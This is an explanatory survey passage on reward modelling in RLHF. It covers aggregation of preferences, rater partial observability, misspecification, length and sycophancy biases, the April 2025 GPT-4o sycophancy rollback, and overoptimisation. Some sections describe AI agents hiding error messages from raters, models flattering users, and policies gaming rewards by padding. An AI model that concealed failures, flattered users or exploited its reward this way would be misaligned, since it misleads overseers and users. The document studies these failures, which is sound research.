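Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model fitted to the users' choices makes it mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the service for the majority but may leave poorer students unable to afford college.

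Casper and colleagues give a numerical example. Suppose raters always value A at 1, but value B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B's average value is four times as high. Numerical ratings would preserve this difference if people gave them consistently, but people find that difficult.

A better loss function cannot solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always rank options correctly by average utility, even with unlimited data, because different sets of utilities can produce the same choices. They also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences has advantages, since a system that served whoever cared most could be dangerous.

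The Borda count also rewards strategic voting. In the example with 60% and 40%, the majority could claim to prefer C to B. B would then win only 40% of its comparisons with C, its average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would come first. A rater would need some idea of how others vote to exploit this, but users who rate a public chatbot could coordinate.

### Giving each response a range of scores

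Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what instructions they had. To address it, they propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns the probability of each of several fixed score levels. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that people may be judging the response by different standards.

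They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had labelled half of its response pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both halves receives no information about which standard applied to each pair. The team then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each test pair contained a safe response and a harmful one, and the jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher.

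| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, using the mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, using a low estimate | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution alone raised the jailbreak rate from 25.1% to 32.1%. The rate fell to 13.4% only when the team scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises responses that look good by one standard and terrible by another. This method was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model. The experiment measured how reward models score existing responses, and the team did not report training a chatbot on the 1st-percentile scores.

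The method also detected the mixture without labels for the two standards. In the mean-and-variance version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out a general framework for probabilistic reward models and derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. Distributional preference learning gives each response a distribution of scores, but its loss treats the scores of two responses as independent draws, so it does not record whether the people who like one are the same people who dislike the other. The mean-and-variance version also cannot represent a cycle of preferences, because it predicts that the response with the higher mean will win more than half the time.

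The developer must also decide how to use the distribution, because training on its mean, its lowest plausible value or the current user's preferences would produce different policies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every preference-learning objective contains a rule for combining people's views, including those that don't use a reward model.

### Raters who see only part of the situation

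Even a single rater with stable values can give misleading labels if they can't see something important. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Its raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object because this looked the same on screen as reaching for it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add this problem to the choice model. They keep the logistic curve but replace the true value of an outcome with the value that the rater expects after seeing part of it:

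$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid o_1]-\mathbb{E}[G\mid o_2]\big)$$

Here o₁ and o₂ are what the rater sees of two attempts at a task, G is the true total reward, and 𝔼 is the average over what the rater believes may have happened. This version omits a constant that sets how consistently the rater chooses. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, an ordinary reward model fitted to these choices learns how good an attempt looks, and the policy then learns to produce attempts that look good.

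In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can use a command that hides error messages. If an untouched system is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, a rater who sees no message and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the attempt at −0.6, compared with −5 for a visible failure. Hiding the error looks better to the rater than showing it until the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at about 83%.

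Raters can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a sceptical rater assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to print a long log to prove that it did the work, even though the rater would rather not read one. Suppose the policy that looks best to raters is not truly one of the best, and no truly best policy looks as good. Lang and colleagues prove that, compared with a truly best policy, it either makes raters overestimate it more, or gives up some true reward to make them underestimate it less, or both.

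A developer who knew what raters believe could correct for those beliefs. In four toy cases with a simulated rater, this correction found the best policy three times, and ordinary RLHF never did. The team attributes one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth case, different rewards were consistent with the same choices, so the labels did not determine which reward was right. The team also proves that when the labels do determine the reward, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. For language models, the harder part is finding out what raters believe about work they cannot see, such as web pages that a chatbot read before it answered.

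### Judging results or judging decisions

In RLHF for robots, the usual reward model adds up the reward for each step in a clip and assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question this assumption with two clips of driving. In the first, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape, which lowers its reward. The first clip has the higher sum, but most people would probably prefer the driving in the second.

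Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, the reward that it gave up compared with the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results, this is

$$\text{regret} = V^{*}(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

V*(s) is the most reward that anyone could still earn from situation s, and r_t is the reward at step t. The clip of the car heading for the wall ends in a situation with a very low V*, so the clip's regret is high.

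The team collected human preferences in a simple grid game. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did and led to policies that better matched people's interests. If people choose by regret but the developer fits summed reward, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the consequences of this mistake.

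When a language model answers a single prompt, the two theories make the same predictions. Both responses start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the V* terms cancel and only the rewards differ. The predictions can differ when a rater compares single replies within a longer conversation. For example, a clarifying question may be worth little on its own but lead to a much better answer in the next turn. The regret theory also assumes that people recognise the best decision when they see it, which is less likely when they know little about the subject.

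### How much harm can a small error do?

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the learned reward. The main mathematical results on this question are about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's actions rather than from comparisons between responses.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation and the inferred reward can still be badly wrong. The squared error in the reward can exceed half of the largest possible value, however small the difference in behaviour. In the paper's example, the person strongly favours the exact actions that appear in the data, but only under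 a narrow range of rewards and within a tiny band around each action. This barely changes overall behaviour, but it enormously changes the probability of the recorded actions, which the fit depends on.

They think such a person is unlikely to exist, and prove a more hopeful result under an extra condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\|^{2}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{true behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour})\big]$$

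θ̃ and θ* are the reward parameters that the developer would infer from the assumed model and from the true one, and D_KL is the KL divergence. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, and c measures how sharply it curves. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

In simulated mazes and a game about landing a spacecraft, the error in the learned reward shrank as the assumed model of human behaviour got closer to the true one. This also held for a model of behaviour built from the play of ten people. But in the landing game, the only unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing pad, which is far simpler than what people want from a chatbot.

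*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because it measures error differently. Its distance between two rewards is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are reversed. Skalse and Abate prove that for any continuous model of behaviour, arbitrarily small errors can lead to distances up to 1. This happens because two rewards can both leave a person almost indifferent, and so produce nearly identical behaviour, while ranking policies in opposite orders. A tiny error in the assumed rate at which the person discounts future rewards can also produce a distance of about 0.5, which means the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one.

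Comparisons have a similar weak point. A score gap of 0.02 predicts that 50.5% of people will prefer the first response, and a gap of −0.02 predicts 49.5%. A bias of one percentage point in people's choices is therefore enough to reverse the order of the two responses.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the squared distance between parameters, which can be tiny even when two rewards rank everything in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best and never establish how often log-concavity holds. But Skalse and Abate's own measure rescales every reward to the same size, so reversing a reward that hardly distinguishes between policies counts as much as reversing one that separates them widely. Their results rule out a general guarantee but don't show that typical human biases cause errors this large.

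In their analysis, a developer can misjudge how consistently people pick the better option without harm, because the error changes all the inferred rewards by the same factor and keeps their order the same. The error still has an effect in RLHF, because doubling every score is equivalent to halving the weight of the KL penalty.

Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that wrong assumptions about people do more harm than irrational behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby prize because they cannot see a better one further away. A model that assumes they can see both infers that the nearby prize is nearly as good. If the model allows for short-sightedness, it avoids this mistake.

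### Is the right order enough?

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend reward modelling by arguing that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, not recover true scores or exact choice rates. Under their assumptions, the Bradley-Terry model does this, and so does a simpler method built on an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response will win. They compared such methods in more than 12,000 experimental setups, using six language models and two datasets.

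The argument works well for best-of-n sampling because only the order of the scores matters there. It cannot help when preferences form a cycle, because then no right order exists. When raters disagree, someone must first decide whether the majority, the Borda count or average utility determines the right order.

The argument is also weaker for policy training, which maximises average scores. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 1 and 10, and the reward model gives them 0, 9 and 10, which keeps them in the correct order. Suppose also that a policy can learn either a cautious style that always produces the middle response, or a bold style that produces the best and the worst equally often. The bold style has the higher true average, 5 against 1, but the reward model gives it an average of 5 and the cautious style 9, so training favours the cautious style. A policy that always produced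 the best response would avoid this choice, but that may not be possible, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move and the same network has to answer every prompt.

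## What do reward models reward besides quality?

A comparison records which response won, but not why. A reward model can reward any feature that tends to accompany winning responses, even if raters never cared about it. Suppose raters like answers with a worked example and don't care about length. In 100 comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer, only the longer one has an example in 50, only the shorter one has one in 20, and both or neither have one in the other 30. Raters pick the answer with the example when only one has it, and otherwise choose at random. The longer answer then wins 50 + 15 = 65 comparisons on average.

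Suppose the longer answer wins 65 of 100 comparisons, and in 70 of the 100 only one answer has a worked example. If the reward model could detect only length, the best Bradley-Terry fit would score the longer answer log(65/35), or about 0.62 points, higher. If it could also detect every worked example, it would give length no credit, because the longer answer wins only half of the 30 pairs that don't differ in this respect. Real reward models probably fall in between, since length is much easier to detect than a good example. If the model detects the difference in half of the 70 pairs, the longer answer wins 40 of the remaining 65, so length still adds log(40/25), or 0.47 points. More comparisons of the same kind would not change this figure, and a policy could raise its score by padding its answers.

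### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer response was preferred in three datasets. The share was 55.7% in about 20,000 human-labelled pairs from OpenAI's WebGPT project, 59.6% in 100,000 pairs from StackExchange votes, and 63.1% in 40,000 pairs from RLCD, a synthetic dataset in which a language model wrote better and worse replies on request.

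These imbalances are mild, but the reward models trained on the data strongly favoured longer responses. When the team sampled eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on StackExchange and 0.67 on RLCD. To find out why, they tracked the score gap for each training pair. Most gaps stayed close to zero, which suggests the reward models learned little from most of the data. Where the gap was large, the longer response usually had the higher score, even in pairs the reward model got badly wrong. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have had a disproportionate effect.

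Training a policy with PPO against the WebGPT reward model raised the average response length from 100 tokens to 230. When responses were grouped into 20-token length bands, reward gains within the bands made up only 2% of the total improvement on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on StackExchange.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored each response only by how close it came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the supervised model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, it won 64% of the time, compared with 63% for PPO. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but this cannot fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight responses from the supervised model gave even longer text and won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that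 the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to add description instead. Some of the reward for length may therefore be justified. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to seek a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these features. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

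Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters preferred, although no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful responses, and truthfulness conflicts with matching the user's views only when the user is wrong.

The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time in a test on 266 common misconceptions. This figure overstates the problem, because each sycophantic answer had been chosen from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a related reward model, while the corrections included no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but still lost to them on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers without internet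 access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more labels from similar raters might not fix the reward model.

Later work suggests that preference data favours agreement unevenly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also contribute.

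### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory.

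Offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user trial. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

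OpenAI gives only an "early assessment" of the cause. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A weighted sum shows how this could happen, using invented numbers because OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the signals. Suppose the main signal deducts 1 point for flattery and user ratings add 2. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points, even though neither signal has changed.

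The account shows that user ratings entered training as a reward and that both the offline tests and the user trial missed the sycophancy, but not that the ratings caused it. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, and does not explain how it converted ratings into rewards or whether it fitted a reward model to them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more definitely that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later account says that user ratings probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

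There is still good reason to suspect ChatGPT users' ratings. Users rate replies that have just praised or corrected their own beliefs, whereas the crowd-workers in the misconception experiment judged answers to someone else's mistaken belief.

### Wording and format

If two responses are changed in a way that doesn't affect which is better, a good reward model should still rank them in the same order. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Some changes imitated ordinary noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others were more artificial, such as putting quotation marks around the text.

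The clearest case was a mathematics test. In the original version, every correct solution put its final answer in a box typeset in LaTeX, and every wrong solution put it under a heading marked "Answer". Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so more than a fifth of its rankings had depended on the format.

All ten reward models in the study lost accuracy when their inputs were changed, both those that returned a score and the language models that picked the better response. Some did worse than chance under the more adversarial changes. Paraphrases and typing errors also caused large drops, although an automatic paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, so some of the lost accuracy may not be due to a flaw in the reward model.

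### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and it inherits some of that model's biases. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten open reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer (about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma). Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

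Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjusting for how positive each word was, the team still found this in five of the ten reward models for "the greatest thing ever" and in eight for "the worst thing ever". Word frequency matters in pretraining but doesn't indicate whether an answer is good, so the team suspects the bias comes from the base model.

They also compared the scores with about 1.8 million choices that visitors to a public website had made between people, things and concepts. The average rank correlation between people and reward models was 0.29, so they put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among more than 7,000 items for the website's visitors, but 6,591st on average for the reward models. The team suggests that words for minority groups often appear in the rejected responses of safety training data, so reward models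 score them lower even in harmless contexts. The visitors were not a representative sample, and a one-word answer gives a reward model very little context.

The comparison between "love" and "freedom" could still reflect differences in model size or training. A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), ruled these out more carefully. It used 54 versions of the question, 27 about the best thing and 27 about the worst, and compared how reward models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends". For the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original language models, before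 any preference training.

The team then trained its own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In separate runs with different amounts of data, about 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both of the others after that many comparisons. A large gap also remained in another group's reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that group had used a training method designed to preserve parts of the base model.

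Few comparisons in a typical dataset depend on whether love is better than freedom, so the labels do little to change what the base model already associates with a good answer. Christian and colleagues tested only a few dimensions of value, and correcting many at once may require more data.

### Remedies and the bias they leave

Filtering the data is the most direct remedy for length bias. Singhal's team dropped pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. They also tried keeping only the roughly half of pairs on which an earlier reward model had been least confident. As a third method, they added pairs comparing a response to the given prompt with a response to a different prompt, to teach the reward model that content matters.

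| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy, length correlation | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched responses added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but the reward model was then barely more accurate than chance, so without balancing it had apparently learned little apart from length. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation. Balancing worked best on StackExchange, where the resulting policy wrote responses averaging 148 tokens instead of 257 and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. Adding mismatched responses was the only method that never reduced accuracy, but it left a correlation of at least 0.35 on every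 dataset.

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract points for length during policy training. On WebGPT and StackExchange, this stopped the policy from improving its reward at all. On RLCD, it cut the average response from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with a policy trained by ordinary PPO.

Developers can try to reduce these biases by adding paired rewrites, in which only the unwanted feature changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses rewrites aimed at specific biases, because generic ones can be too similar to one another to help. In the worked example, a developer could add 100 pairs in which the longer answer is a padded copy of the shorter one, and label them as ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the longer answer now wins 115 of 200 comparisons, and a reward model that detects only length would favor it by 0.30 points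 instead of 0.62, about half the original bias.

Wu and colleagues used paraphrases and added an explicit penalty for scoring them differently. Their reward model learned from numerical ratings, with the loss

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here s is the rating of response y, ỹ is a paraphrase of y, and α is the weight of the penalty, set to 10. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly before and after the changes in wording and format.

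| Type of prompt | Standard training: before, after | With the paraphrase penalty: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the loss of accuracy on chat prompts and also helped with changes that were nothing like paraphrases. But accuracy on the original prompts fell in every category, and on safety prompts the new reward model was less accurate than the old one even after the changes. On reasoning prompts, the changes still reduced the new model's accuracy by almost 16 percentage points.

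The new reward model led to better responses than the standard one, both in best-of-n sampling with 64 responses per prompt and in fine-tuning on responses chosen this way. They won up to 59% of comparisons judged by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the training paraphrases.

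## What happens when a policy is optimised against a flawed reward?

Training against a biased reward model can still improve a policy for a while. With further training, the policy's score from the reward model often keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people target it.

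### How an accurate reward model misleads a policy

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length. An answer of ℓ hundred words has a true quality of 4ℓ − ℓ², which rises up to 200 words and then falls. The starting policy writes between 50 and 150 words, and raters compare 50-word answers, worth 1.75 points, with 150-word answers, worth 3.75. A reward model that is linear in length fits these comparisons perfectly by adding 2 points for every 100 words.

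| Answer length | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| 200 words | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| 300 words | 3.00 | 6.75 |
| 400 words | 0.00 | 8.75 |

As training moves the policy from 100 words to 200, its answers improve. Beyond 200 words they get worse, but the reward model's score keeps rising at the same rate. Testing the reward model on new pairs from the starting policy would not reveal this error, because those answers run from 50 to 150 words, and in that range the longer answer is always better. The error appears only under distribution shift, once the policy writes longer answers.

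Optimisation also has a simpler effect, which needs no shift. Picking the response with the highest score tends to pick one that the reward model has overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings an average gain in quality of

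$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If true quality and the noise in the reward score have equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Quality still rises with the score, so noise of this kind cannot make a policy worse. Gao and colleagues expect that distribution shift causes most of the decline in their experiments.

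### The gold-reward-model experiment

Measuring how quality rises and falls during training would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people. They chose InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as this gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout optimisation.

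They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constant a determines the early gains, and b determines how quickly errors reduce them. Both differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. The team found these formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

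Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak lies at d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak lies at

$$d = e^{a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

The example in the table uses invented constants, with a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling and a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n sampling.

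| KL divergence | Responses drawn per prompt (n) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 100 | out of reach | – | 0.39 |

In this example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats under best-of-n sampling and about 20 nats under reinforcement learning, where it reaches 0.90. The location of the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on a/b, so it is very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. Lowering b by a tenth, to 0.18, moves the peak from 20 nats to 35. A developer without a gold reward model would have trouble predicting when to stop optimising.

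In the real experiment too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

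Policies optimised against larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and b fell smoothly as proxy size grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and beyond that more comparisons helped all of them. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but one pass over four times as many comparisons was much better. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, so its greater size did not make it exploit the proxy faster.

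As in the DeepMind experiment, one reward model both supplied the labels and scored the results, which hides any gap between its scores and what people want. The proxies and the gold model also came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that the measurements cannot show. Gao and colleagues warn that their trends may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the policies they tested were not that capable.

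### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

The 2022 experiment produced no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed quality. Roughly,

$$\text{gain in true quality}\;\lesssim\; s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}}$$

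Here s is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The best of m normal draws is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, so even a perfect reading of the labels could not find a better response than that.

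The formula also suggests that a KL budget much larger than log(pM) brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons add only log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the useful budget.

To test the formula, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Because √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well, the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels.

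In the simplified model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so the limit need not apply to them in this form. The experiment only reweighted or selected existing responses, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human labels to future work.

### How small does the error have to be?

A policy's regret is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error by the reward model on the training data guarantees low regret, but that at any fixed level of error, some distributions of training data allow high regret.

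A reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the training data cover 1,000 equally common responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the model scores 999 of them correctly but gives 1 to a worthless response that should get 0, its average error is only 0.001. A policy that maximises this reward could write the worthless response every time.

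If the average error is below 0.0001, no single score can be off by more than 0.1, and the policy loses at most 0.2. But if the data cover a million equally common responses, the same average error again allows a worthless response to get a top score. A prompt has so many possible responses that no achievable error rate gives such a guarantee.

This worst-case result shows that a harmful reward model can fit the data, not that training tends to produce one. Real errors spread over many similar responses, and some are harmless or even help training. A policy may also never find the one response that the reward model gets badly wrong. But optimisation searches for high scores, so the developer cannot assume that it will miss such a response.

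*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with a milder error. A policy can give three responses to a prompt, each with some probability of being acceptable to the user. The reward puts 60% of its weight on that probability and 40% on a spurious feature.

| Response | Starting probability | Chance of being acceptable | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
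| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This reward looks good on the starting policy's responses, correctly ranking more than 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from that policy. It errs only on pairs that include the third response, which the policy rarely produces.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives the effect of training. The starting policy's average acceptability is 0.743.

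| Weight of the KL penalty | Share of the third response | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.40 |

Moderate training helps because it replaces the second response with the first. Stronger training increasingly favours the third response because it leads the first by 0.02 points, and once the weight drops below about 0.008, the policy is worse than before training. Gans also proves that training cannot lower the average if the reward equals acceptability, so the harm comes from combining a small reward error with strong optimisation.

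### Why unlimited data may not be enough

Statisticians call an estimate consistent if it approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that standard RLHF is inconsistent when the reward model is misspecified.

With unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, fitting leads to the parameters θ° that have the lowest loss on that policy's responses. After some training, the policy writes different responses, and the parameters that best predict people's choices between those are θ*. By definition,

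$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta^{\circ})\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta^{*})$$

where the loss is the average over the current policy's responses. The two sides are generally equal only at the first update, before the policy has moved. Afterwards the reward model is the best fit to the wrong distribution, so the updates generally push the policy in a somewhat wrong direction, and it may never reach the best policy however many labels the developer collects.

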